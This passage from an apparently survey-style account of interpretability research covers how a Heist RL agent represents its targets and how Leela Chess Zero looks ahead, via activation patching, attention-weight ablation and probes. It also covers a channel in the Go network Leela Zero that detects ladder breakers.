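The decoding results support the first half of this better than the second. The target is almost perfectly decodable from conv2a to conv4a and becomes less so afterward. But the direction is already as decodable in conv3a as in fc1, and the best later layer improves on conv3a by less than four percentage points. The network evidently does some of the computation that finds a direction while the target is still almost perfectly decodable.

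The low scores for fc3 are puzzling because the agent's move comes out of that layer. The student attributes the drop to compression into the final output, but some information about direction must survive there, and the probe may have missed it.

In conv1a, five individual channels identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. A probe on the whole layer could have relied on those channels, so its low score of 20% probably reflects how the student trained or scored it more than what the layer contains. The network thus has specialized channels at the very beginning, where it recognizes objects, and the sharing appears in later layers.

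### Looking for separate goals inside the shared channels

A channel may seem to serve every target only because the network has packed several distinct signals into it. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, can help separate such signals. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes how its encoder turns each set of activations into a code in which almost every number is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that code. Ideally, each number in the code, called a latent, stands for one thing.

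The student trained five autoencoders for conv3a and five for conv4a, with four times as many latents as the layer has channels. If the network had a separate signal for each target, some latents should have responded only to the green key and others only to the red key. The student found no such latents, and the latents showed the same differences in level as the original channels.

A second test used a forked maze with each of the four targets at the end of a different arm. The student set one channel or one latent to a chosen value at a single location and recorded where the agent went. The same channel or latent could attract the agent to different targets when set to different values. But most of the values that worked were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The student therefore treats this test as evidence about the structure of the weights, and the zeroing of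 regions as stronger evidence about how the network normally works.

The autoencoders are a weaker check than they appear. They rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, and the agent played about as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals. But an autoencoder could achieve this by more or less copying the channels, and would then show the same pattern they do.

Results from a different agent also make the check harder to interpret. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a box-pushing agent, features from sparse autoencoders predicted the agent's actions less well than individual channels did. The average gap was 5.9% in F1, a score that counts both false alarms and misses. The autoencoders added nothing there because single channels already had clear meanings. An autoencoder could therefore find no further structure whether channels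 are specialized or shared, so the evidence for sharing in Heist has to come mainly from the channels themselves.

### Steering without a dedicated channel

The student suggests that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one. The comparison with the mouse can't establish that, because the two agents also differ in their game, depth and training levels. The fixed order of the keys may matter most. An agent that always collects blue, then green, then red can rely on a record of its progress, but one whose targets came in a different order each time might need to represent them separately. Nobody has compared fixed and varied orders on this network.

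The results also come from one game and mostly from one saved version of the network. The student found spatial gating in other versions from the same training run, but the roles of particular channels drifted, so the set of thirteen may not carry over even to a version saved slightly earlier or later in training. The large offsets also put the network in states it doesn't normally reach, and the student accepts that they may not work through the mechanism the network ordinarily uses to choose a target.

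*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to steer an agent in Craftax, a survival game with many possible goals. The researchers trained linear probes for candidate goals and hoped to use what the probes learned as steering vectors. They could partly redirect the agent's goal-dependent reflexes but found no long-range reasoning they could redirect. Changing a target in Heist likewise doesn't imply that the agent has a planner.

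In the mouse agent, researchers found channels that tracked the cheese and then used them to steer the agent. In Heist, they could steer the agent to the green key even though no channel in the edited layer was specific to that key. Failing to find a green-key channel in that layer therefore doesn't show that the agent can't be steered to the green key. The offset that steers it there changes every activation in the layer, so its success gives no reason to think that the goal is stored in any particular part of the layer.

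## A chess network that represents its own future moves

The mouse and the key-collecting agent both have internal records of their targets, but researchers found no record of the moves needed to reach those targets. Jenner and colleagues looked for such a record in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest deep neural chess engine. In some difficult positions, its network stores information about the move it will make after the opponent's reply and uses that information to choose its present move. A single attention head often carries the information from the later move to the present one. Dozens of other heads across all the layers seem to help compute the later move's consequences.

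### One list of numbers for each square

The full engine combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. It takes in one position and, in a single pass, gives every legal move a probability. Programmers wrote only the external search, so any look-ahead inside the network must come from training. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without the search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

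The network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. The network learned to imitate the results of an earlier model's tree searches, so it scored well when a single forward pass could predict the result of a long search.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream, a list of 768 numbers. The list initially encodes the piece on the square, if any, and a fixed code for the other squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the source square (where the piece starts) and the target square (where it lands).

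The team based its hypothesis on this last detail. If the network scores the present move from the squares involved in it, it might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. The team would then know which squares to examine in any position.

The original network takes in past positions as well as the current one, which would have made it hard to produce altered boards for the experiments. The researchers therefore first trained it a little further to work without this history, and it played just as well afterward.

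### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

The team's main example is a puzzle that takes three moves, counting each side's turn as one. White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6), which puts Black's king in check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h column in front of the king. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The first move gives away a knight, so it is good only because the rook can deliver checkmate two moves later.

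To find many such puzzles, the team started with 900,000 from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. Their early results on puzzles like these were noisy, and Jenner thinks this was because many could be solved by matching patterns. So they brought in a much weaker chess network, with only 390,000 parameters, and applied three filters:

- The weak network had to give each of the winning side's moves a probability of 10% or less, so that every one of them was hard to find.
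- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%. When Leela fails a puzzle, researchers don't know which of many wrong lines to look for inside it.
- The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious and there was one third move to look for.

After filtering, about 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering. Usually, the first player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6. The effects the team measured are generally much stronger in these puzzles, so the averages describe sacrifices better than they describe chess as a whole.

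The team set the thresholds by looking through a few puzzles and didn't tune them to improve the results, but they adopted the weak network after seeing noisy results without it. Jenner reports that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The study can therefore show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does.

The team also used the weak network to choose boards for activation patching, which requires a second board to copy activations from. When they used a random position, many parts of the network seemed important, so they needed a "corrupted" board that was almost the same as the original but on which the winning move no longer worked. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered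 the weak network's probability for it. From these they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the example, the corrupted board differs at h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. A pawn there would block the rook's attack and prevent the checkmate. A player who considered only the knight's move and its immediate result would have little reason to care about h6.

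### Patching the square where the rook will land

The team patched one square in one layer at a time, using activations from the corrupted board, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. The log odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

so a probability of 50% has log odds of 0.

In the early layers of the example, patching h6 had the largest effect, as one would expect, since the two boards differ only there. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, again as expected, since the network reads the score of the knight's move partly from that square. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

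The same pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. As a strict comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

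The effect varies widely between puzzles. Jenner told Filan (2024), in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed essentially no effect even after filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and often found a reasonable explanation, but Jenner accepts that this may not convince readers. Leela may have solved some of them by rules of thumb, without looking ahead.

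Patching doesn't single out the opponent's reply. In the example, the reply lands on g6, the same square as the first move, so patching can't tell the two apart. But in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the second move's target doesn't stand out either. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. They also don't know why Leela seems to keep its information on target squares and not on source squares. If the network played through the line one move at a time, the reply would presumably leave some trace, so these gaps are a reason not to assume its look-ahead works that way.

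Patching also doesn't show what the activations at h4 represent. They might represent a rook arriving and giving checkmate, or only an open path from h4 to the king. A commenter on the forum post by Jenner and colleagues objects that a network that merely recognized multi-move patterns would give the same results.

### A single attention weight

Information stored at h4 can affect the score of the knight's move only if it reaches one of the squares from which the network computes that score. To find what carries it there, the team patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

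Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. In L12H12, the weight that sets how much information moves from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example) was often large. In 29.8% of puzzles, it was the largest of the 4,096.

Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", meaning from later chess moves to earlier ones. This happens within a single pass through the network.

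To test whether this transfer matters, the team set only that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which is not far below the average effect of patching the whole square at layer 10. When they kept this weight and zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights, the effect was much smaller. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so such a large effect from one of them is remarkable. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target matters most after layer 12.

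The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The team repeated its experiments with the estimated chance of winning in place of the probability of the correct move and got similar results. This is weaker confirmation than an independent test would give, because both outputs draw on the same 15 layers.

The single-weight result also implies that the weight has a smaller effect in most puzzles, and that in about 70% of them it isn't the largest weight in its head. Other routes probably carry information from the later move to the present one, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a target square.

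### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation suggest that the third move's target square holds important information. The team then trained a probe to test whether it could decode the move itself from the activations.

They modeled the probe on L12H12. It combines two squares' lists through a pair of matrices, as an attention head does, but the team trained these matrices for the purpose. It starts from the target of the first move, t₁, which a researcher can get from Leela's output. It then gives each square y a probability of being the target of the third move, t₃:

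Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the lists for the two squares after some layer, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The formula is called bilinear because it multiplies one square's list by the other's. In the example, the probe starts from g6 and should score h4 highest of the 64 squares. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then starts from h4 and should identify d4 as the square the rook comes from.

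The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third move's target mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, which passes along information about the board but has learned nothing about chess. Picking a square at random would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can evidently predict some targets from the board alone, but most of its success depends on what Leela learned in training.

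Leela may still not represent the third move itself. It could represent many useful facts about the current board, such as which squares a rook could safely check the king from, and a probe could piece the third move together from these. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would leave it very unclear what was going on inside the network. The probe is useful mainly because its results are plainly about future moves. The patching and ablation results provide causal evidence but need some interpretation. The 92% figure also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line. In an ordinary position with several reasonable replies, there may be no single third move to predict.

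In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated all three kinds of experiment on the same network. They selected 23,601 solved puzzles using the same criteria, and their probe reached 90%. The single weight in L12H12 also mattered in many puzzles where Leela's final answer was wrong.

The probe has not given researchers a way to change Leela's plan. Subtracting the direction the probe found often made Leela play worse, but so did arbitrary changes to the activations. When Filan interviewed Jenner, the team had not made Leela choose a different move by adding such a direction. Researchers therefore had less control over Leela's next moves than over the mouse's target.

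### Dozens of heads for the consequences of a move

L12H12 can pass on the information that a rook on h4 would be decisive, but another part of the network has to work that out. The team looked through attention patterns in random positions and found many heads whose weights closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square is linked mainly to the squares a knight's move away.

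| Type of head | Number found |
|---|---|
| Knight | 22 |
| Bishop | 27 |
| Rook | 29 |
| All three | 78 of 360 |

These piece-movement heads make up more than a fifth of the network's heads and are spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers. The team found weaker signs of heads for other pieces. The queen, which moves like a rook and a bishop combined, seems to have at most a handful, and the team suspects that the network handles it with the rook and bishop heads. Pawns are harder to classify because they capture differently than they move, and few of the puzzles begin with a king move.

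Heads like these would help even a network that never looked ahead, for instance by detecting which pieces are under attack now. Jenner and colleagues suspected that Leela also uses them for positions that pieces will reach in later moves. If a rook will move to h4, the rook heads could spread information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

They tested this by blocking information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that moves there. They left the link to that piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but would have trouble working out what the piece would do next. In the example, the rook moves from d4 to h4, so the test would zero the weights with which every square except d4 takes information from h4 in all 29 rook heads. They ran the test only on puzzles with lines longer than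 three moves, which excludes the example because its third move ends the game and leaves nothing more to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece or blocking a random square had little effect. The drop therefore depends on choosing the heads for the piece that will move and the square it will move to, as one would expect if the network uses these heads to examine that move.

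Large effects were much more common here than with the single weight in L12H12, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because blocking the rook heads removes about 1,800 weights instead of one, and the puzzles are different. The test also blocks everything that leaves the square through those heads, whether or not it concerns the consequences of the move. If the first move's target is a rook's move away from the third move's target, some of the blocked information could be returning to the present decision. The 60% may therefore partly measure this return of information, which is also L12H12's function.

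Even with that qualification, the two findings suggest very different degrees of localization. L12H12 is the most conspicuous head in the network, and a researcher looking for "the look-ahead component" would probably find it first. But it can only move information that earlier layers have already put on the later move's square, much as the last channel of the imaginary robot passed on a route that forty other channels had computed. The heads that seem to do more of the computing are numerous and spread through the whole depth of the network. Jenner and colleagues say these heads probably have many simpler uses too, so removing them to stop Leela from looking ahead would probably also damage its processing of the current position.

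Even the 78 heads are an incomplete list of the parts involved in look-ahead. The team expects that many other heads, not specialized in one type of piece, also take part. The team's experiments on heads also leave out the small network in each layer that processes every square separately.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of part in a newer and stronger Leela network. For each part of each layer, they trained a substitute that breaks that part's work into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any square. In a puzzle with the same key moves, knight to g6 and then rook to h4, a cluster of features for rook attacks was active on h4, and other features carried this information back to g6. The researchers take this as support for the earlier findings.

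In another position, three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, play much the same role, marking a square as controlled by a bishop. A checkmating queen move depended on the bishop's control of one square. Cutting the flow from the bishop to that square in all three features lowered the probability of the queen move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. A much stronger intervention on the same features lowered it to 0.7%, so the features do influence the move, but the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Since the substitutes only approximate the original layers, these traces may leave out part of the computation. Like the piece-movement heads, they still suggest that the network repeats similar work at several depths.

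### One line of play

Jenner and colleagues use puzzles that each have a single best line, and in every experiment they look for moves from that line. They therefore claim that Leela looks ahead, but not that it searches. They don't have a precise account of how the look-ahead works, and they warn that chess may favor it unusually strongly.

In the interview with Filan, Jenner described two procedures that the experiments don't distinguish. The network might start from a promising checkmate and find a move that prepares it, which could involve only one line. Or it might consider several possible moves and evaluate each by what could follow, which is close to an ordinary search. Jenner also mentioned a network that examines one promising line and, if the line fails, uses a rule of thumb to pick a move that looks safe. Such a network would look ahead without comparing alternatives in any depth.

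Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. When they interfered with one of the moves, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate dropped by more than the separate effects would predict. The network thus seemed to treat either move as sufficient. The team never published this trial because they had no easy way to find enough such positions for a proper experiment. Even a larger trial would leave some doubt about search, because a network could register two wins without comparing them to choose its move.

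The team didn't look for a place where Leela represents the goal of winning. Jenner considers the results only mildly useful for AI safety and thinks it quite unlikely that the network contains a search that could be given a different goal. Leela could judge positions by many chess-specific rules without representing the goal of winning anywhere. In that case, it wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, even if later work found that it compares many lines of play.

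## Does the chess network calculate? Other positions, the pattern-recognition objection, and ladders in Go

Cruz sorted the puzzles from the original chess experiments by type and found that the heads that matter, including L12H12, change from one type to the next. The objection that Leela only recognizes multi-move patterns also remains open. Leela may have learned to recognize arrangements of pieces in which a certain move usually wins, without working out what follows from the move.

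### The important head changes with the type of puzzle

Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The earlier example, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, is a 112. Cruz patched each attention head separately in each type of three-move puzzle.

| Type | What happens | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues on another square | L12H12 |
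| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | None |
| 123 | The moves land on three different squares | None |

Patching L12H12 in the 112 puzzles lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in any three-move type. That would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%.

The two heads in the 111 puzzles probably do a different job, because all three moves land on the same square and no head needs to carry information from the third move's square to the first's. When Cruz zeroed individual weights in these heads, removing the links between the important squares had little effect. It remains unclear what the heads do.

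Patching the third move's target square has a strong effect in 112 puzzles, a moderate one in 123 puzzles and a weak one in 122 puzzles, so Leela may still use information about the third move in 122 and 123 puzzles even though no head is prominent there. Several heads may contribute jointly in 123 puzzles, in which case patching them one at a time would reveal little. Leela may also rely less on look-ahead in these positions.

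L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In some longer puzzles without checkmate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more. A researcher who started with those puzzles might have picked L12H17 as the look-ahead head.

### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz also extended the original experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth.

Patching the fifth move's target square had some effect in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect was strong in 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely noticeable in 11233. The last three digits of these labels follow the patterns 112, 123 and 122, and the effects rank in the same order as for those shorter patterns. L12H12 also seems to respond to the pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the third's and directly to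 the first's. At least one type, 12334, doesn't fit this rule.

A general routine for following a line of play would probably reuse the same parts at different depths, so the reuse in Leela is mild evidence for such a routine. But a head that links a capture on one square to a follow-up on another could be useful at any point in a line without calculating anything, and Cruz describes the mechanisms as general pattern-matching.

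The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its target square has a small effect, and a probe decodes the square only slightly better than the same kind of probe does on a network with random weights. Few of these puzzles were available, so the filter was also looser. It allowed puzzles where the weak network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%, so more of them may be solvable by rules of thumb. Cruz thinks seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

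Cruz's probes also decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares involved in those moves had no significant direct effect. Leela thus seems to store the opponent's replies but may use them only indirectly. Some of the probes' accuracy on the second move comes from the board itself, since a probe on the random network also did fairly well there.

### Two lines at once

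Jenner's small trial had left open whether Leela follows more than one line. To test this, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles and found 609 with two suitable lines. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in both lines at least 70%. The best line couldn't end in checkmate. The player's pieces had to land on four different squares, two in each line, so that Cruz could tell the lines apart by patching.

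Leela's preference between the two lines, A and B, shifted toward A when Cruz patched the target square of B's first move, and toward B when Cruz patched the target square of A's first move. Patching the square of B's *third* move often shifted the preference toward A as well.

The effect of the first moves isn't surprising. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. If both moves start at 45% and patching lowers B's score by 1 in log odds, A's probability rises to about 63% even though A's score hasn't changed.

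The effect of the third moves is more informative because it suggests that, within a single pass, each first move's score depends on what can happen later in its own line. L12H12 also appears to carry information within each line but little between the two lines. Leela may therefore look ahead along A and B in parallel and compare them only at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities.

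This is search in a loose sense, because the network gives two candidate moves scores that reflect later moves, then chooses between them. But Leela scores every legal move in every position, and a network that relied only on rules of thumb would do the same. The experiment doesn't show how Leela arrives at the two lines or whether it evaluates the positions at the end of them. The sample is also unusual, since it includes only puzzles where Leela was nearly undecided, and small, with groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles. The results make it more likely that Leela follows more than one line, but they don't identify a search procedure.

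### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues asked which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped early. They set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero, then passed the result to the part of the network that normally turns the final activations into move probabilities. This produced a separate chess player for each layer, and each pair of players played 400 games.

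| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

A player rated 400 Elo points above another should score about 91% against them. The network's rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 in the last three layers.

The sharp rise begins in the layer that contains L12H12, which fits the head's role in passing on information about later moves. But layers 13 and 14 each add more than layer 12 does, so one head can't explain the whole rise. Improvement is slow before layer 12, but the earlier layers may still store useful information on the squares of later moves, where the output stage can't yet use it to score the first move.

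Progress on individual puzzles is less steady. In one puzzle, the winning move gives up a rook on g4. Its probability was 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, behind two safer rook moves. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if some intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the full network doesn't. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, keeping only those in which Leela finds the player's later moves once the first has been played.

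An intermediate layer could rank a winning sacrifice first without any look-ahead, especially because early and middle layers tend to favor aggressive moves. To test for look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the third move's target square mattered and the correct move was still first after layer 13. They cut the single weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead.

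Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%, so the second head can partly compensate for the loss of the first. Such backup might also help explain why no single head stood out in Cruz's 123 puzzles. The true share of early solutions that depend on look-ahead could be higher still, because information can reach the first move's square by other routes.

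Leela's training targets don't seem to favor dropping these solutions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally produces those targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They attribute the reversals to the last layers' preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. Using measures of king safety and threats from the chess engine Stockfish 8, they found that later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own position.

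They also steered layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

The steering result supports the explanation about safe play, but it is weaker evidence that Leela had already worked out the solutions. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it was not only recovering earlier solutions. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so a push toward boldness would help even without look-ahead. The experiment that cut the attention weights is better evidence that Leela had already worked out the solutions. It implies that information about a winning line can be present and affect the scores in the middle of the network without determining the move that Leela plays.

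### Calculation or learned patterns?

The patterns in the forum commenter's objection include where pieces will be able to move later. One such pattern might be a knight that can give check on g6, a pawn that has to capture it, and a rook that can then reach h4, on the open column in front of the king. To recognize this pattern, Leela would have to represent that the rook can reach h4. Patching h4 would then affect Leela's output, and a probe could decode the rook's move, even if Leela had no general way to work out the consequences of a move.

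The two explanations differ in how well the ability should carry over to new positions. A general procedure can handle arrangements that never came up in training, whereas a network that relies on patterns has to see many examples of each pattern before it learns all the details that must hold for the pattern to apply.

The commenter looked for a difference in Leela's estimate of its chance of winning. If Leela picks the first move of a forced checkmate because it has found the checkmate, this estimate should be high. If it picks the move because similar moves tend to work, the estimate could be moderate or low.

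The test used problems that people composed as challenges. They look unlike ordinary game positions, and their solutions are usually hard to guess. The commenter collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German association of chess composers, removed those with nonstandard rules, and checked the solutions with Stockfish. In many of the remaining problems, White wins easily and the difficulty is to find the fastest win, which Leela never learned to do. So the commenter kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

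Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 checkmate problems. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% in the problems it solved and 30% in those it didn't, regardless of how many moves the checkmate took. Leela also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, though a player who calculates should find the longer ones harder. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate dropped to around zero, even in problems that Leela solved.

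The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepts that the results don't rule out look-ahead altogether. Leela might rely mostly on patterns and only occasionally benefit from looking ahead.

Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often picks the right move because it looks natural, without detecting why it works. Jenner's team had added the weak-network filter to remove such puzzles. The commenter had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it would select puzzles transformers are bad at.

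Later figures from Sandmann and colleagues support part of Jenner's reply. Leela's estimated chance of winning averaged 63.0% in their solved puzzles, which had passed the weak-network filter, and 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles. This gap is about 41 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the composed problems, so Leela's estimate and its choice of move agree much better in puzzles like those Jenner's team used.

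This agreement still doesn't reveal how Leela finds the move. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, the estimate for a position should be close to a weighted average of the estimates after each possible move:

V(s) = Σₘ π(m | s) · V(s after m)

Here V is the estimated chance of winning, and π(m | s) is the probability that Leela gives to move m in position s. Suppose Leela gives the winning move 40% and spreads the rest over many others. If its estimate is 90% after the winning move and 10% after the others, its estimate for the current position is

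0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

or 42%. Leela would choose the correct move and still give itself less than an even chance of winning. The 40% average in the composed problems may therefore come from divided move probabilities, and doesn't show that Leela missed the checkmate. The 63.0% average isn't proof of calculation either, because a network that recognized the winning move from a pattern would also give it a high probability.

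The two sides partly agree. Jenner finds it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The commenter argues mainly against the idea that Leela does search or reasoning, while Jenner and colleagues claim only that it does look-ahead.

Their remaining disagreement is largely about concepts. The commenter expects a network that learns a real search algorithm to reach a turning point in training, after which it can discard much of its stored knowledge. This happens in some toy tasks, but the commenter doubts it happens in Leela. Jenner would also say Leela hasn't reached such a point, but doesn't see a natural turning point between a table of memorized moves and a brute-force search, both of which are far from what Leela does.

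### Tests on unfamiliar chess

Neither side could name an experiment whose results they would clearly predict differently. The commenter suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should still be useful there, unlike many patterns from ordinary chess. Jenner expected retraining to be faster than training a new network, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning on helpmates would not settle the dispute.

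While studying L12H12, Cruz made some 112 puzzles by hand in which the two most likely first moves both led to checkmate on the player's next turn, because none of the four million Lichess puzzles was like this. Leela didn't always choose one of the checkmates, even in relatively simple positions. Cruz suggests that such positions may never have come up in training, which would fit the pattern account. But Leela's training doesn't particularly reward a fast checkmate over a slower win, so these failures are weak evidence for that account.

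The variant Chess960 makes a larger change by shuffling the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a transformer that reaches a rating of 2750 in standard chess without external search but falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. Much of its strength evidently depends on familiar arrangements. But this was a different network from Leela, and a rating reflects many skills. Even a player who calculates has to judge the position at the end of each line of moves, and that judgment may fail when the position looks strange.

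*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer that can produce a move for any board position, using Stockfish 17 as the reference for good play. On unfamiliar positions, the transformer showed signs of compositionality, roughly the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. This ability would help a network that calculates, but it could also come from combining small patterns.

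Controlling the training data, as the commenter also suggests, would be more informative. Researchers could remove every example of one checkmating combination from the training games but keep examples of its separate moves. They could then test the network on positions where that combination is the only way to win. A network that had learned only whole combinations should usually fail, while one that works out consequences should often succeed. Because each line ends in checkmate, the network wouldn't need to judge an unfamiliar final position. The researchers could then repeat the patching experiments to see whether the squares of later moves still mattered.

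### Reading a ladder in Go

The same question arises for Leela Zero, a network that plays the board game Go. In 2023, a researcher found one channel in the network that largely determines how it evaluates a *ladder*, a sequence of forced moves.

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty crossing. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group touching only one empty crossing. The defender adds a stone there so that the group touches two, the attacker fills one of them, and the process repeats. The stones form a staircase across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the staircase's path, the group can connect to it and escape.

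Whether the attacker should continue a ladder can therefore depend on a single stone far away. A person can check by playing out the moves in their head. This is look-ahead but not search, because each move forces the next.

The researcher made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. Leela Zero typically gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. The researcher then patched activations from the boards with breakers into runs on the boards without them. Each patch's score was the change it caused in the move's log probability, scaled so that 100% meant the whole difference between the two boards.

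Leela Zero has 40 layers (each a block with two convolutions) and 256 channels per layer. Copying channel 118 in the first five layers scored 79.9%, while the next best channel scored 15.7%. The copied activations are 1,805 of the about 3.7 million numbers in all the layers.

The computation that produces and uses this signal is much less concentrated. The researcher identified 154 layer-channel pairs that help form the signal, but these reproduced only about 40% of channel 118's effect. After the first five layers, the influence on the move spreads across much of the network. The researcher judged that a complete map of the parts involved would be impractical to find and too large to mean much.

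Channel 118 also seems to recognize a shape rather than calculate how the ladder ends. When the researcher moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed almost the same. The channel therefore seems to detect a stone in a place where it would break a ladder, whether or not there is one, and later layers must combine this with other information about the board.

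The speed of the computation supports the same conclusion. A ladder that runs eight squares diagonally takes about 30 moves to play out. Information can travel at most two squares per layer in each direction, so a breaker eight squares away can't affect the ladder move until the fourth layer, yet the channel already responds strongly to it by the fifth. That is too few layers for the network to follow the moves one by one, but enough to detect a stone along the diagonal.

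Leela Zero was also much worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than the ones in the main experiment. The researcher suspects this is because players seldom play ladders out, so long ones are rare in real games. A general procedure for following forced moves should depend less on how often each length appeared in training. The network also has separate mechanisms for the four directions a ladder can run, but this is weaker evidence against a general procedure, because convolutional networks don't automatically treat a rotated board the same way.

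A researcher could run a similar test on the chess example by moving the white knight so that it can no longer reach g6, while leaving the rook and the black king in place. If the activations on h4 stayed the same, they would probably represent only that the rook can reach a useful square. If they changed, they would depend on the sacrifice that makes the rook move decisive, as one would expect from look-ahead. But a detailed multi-move pattern would also include the knight, so this test could rule out only the simpler kind of pattern recognition.

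## A Sokoban agent whose plan can be read square by square

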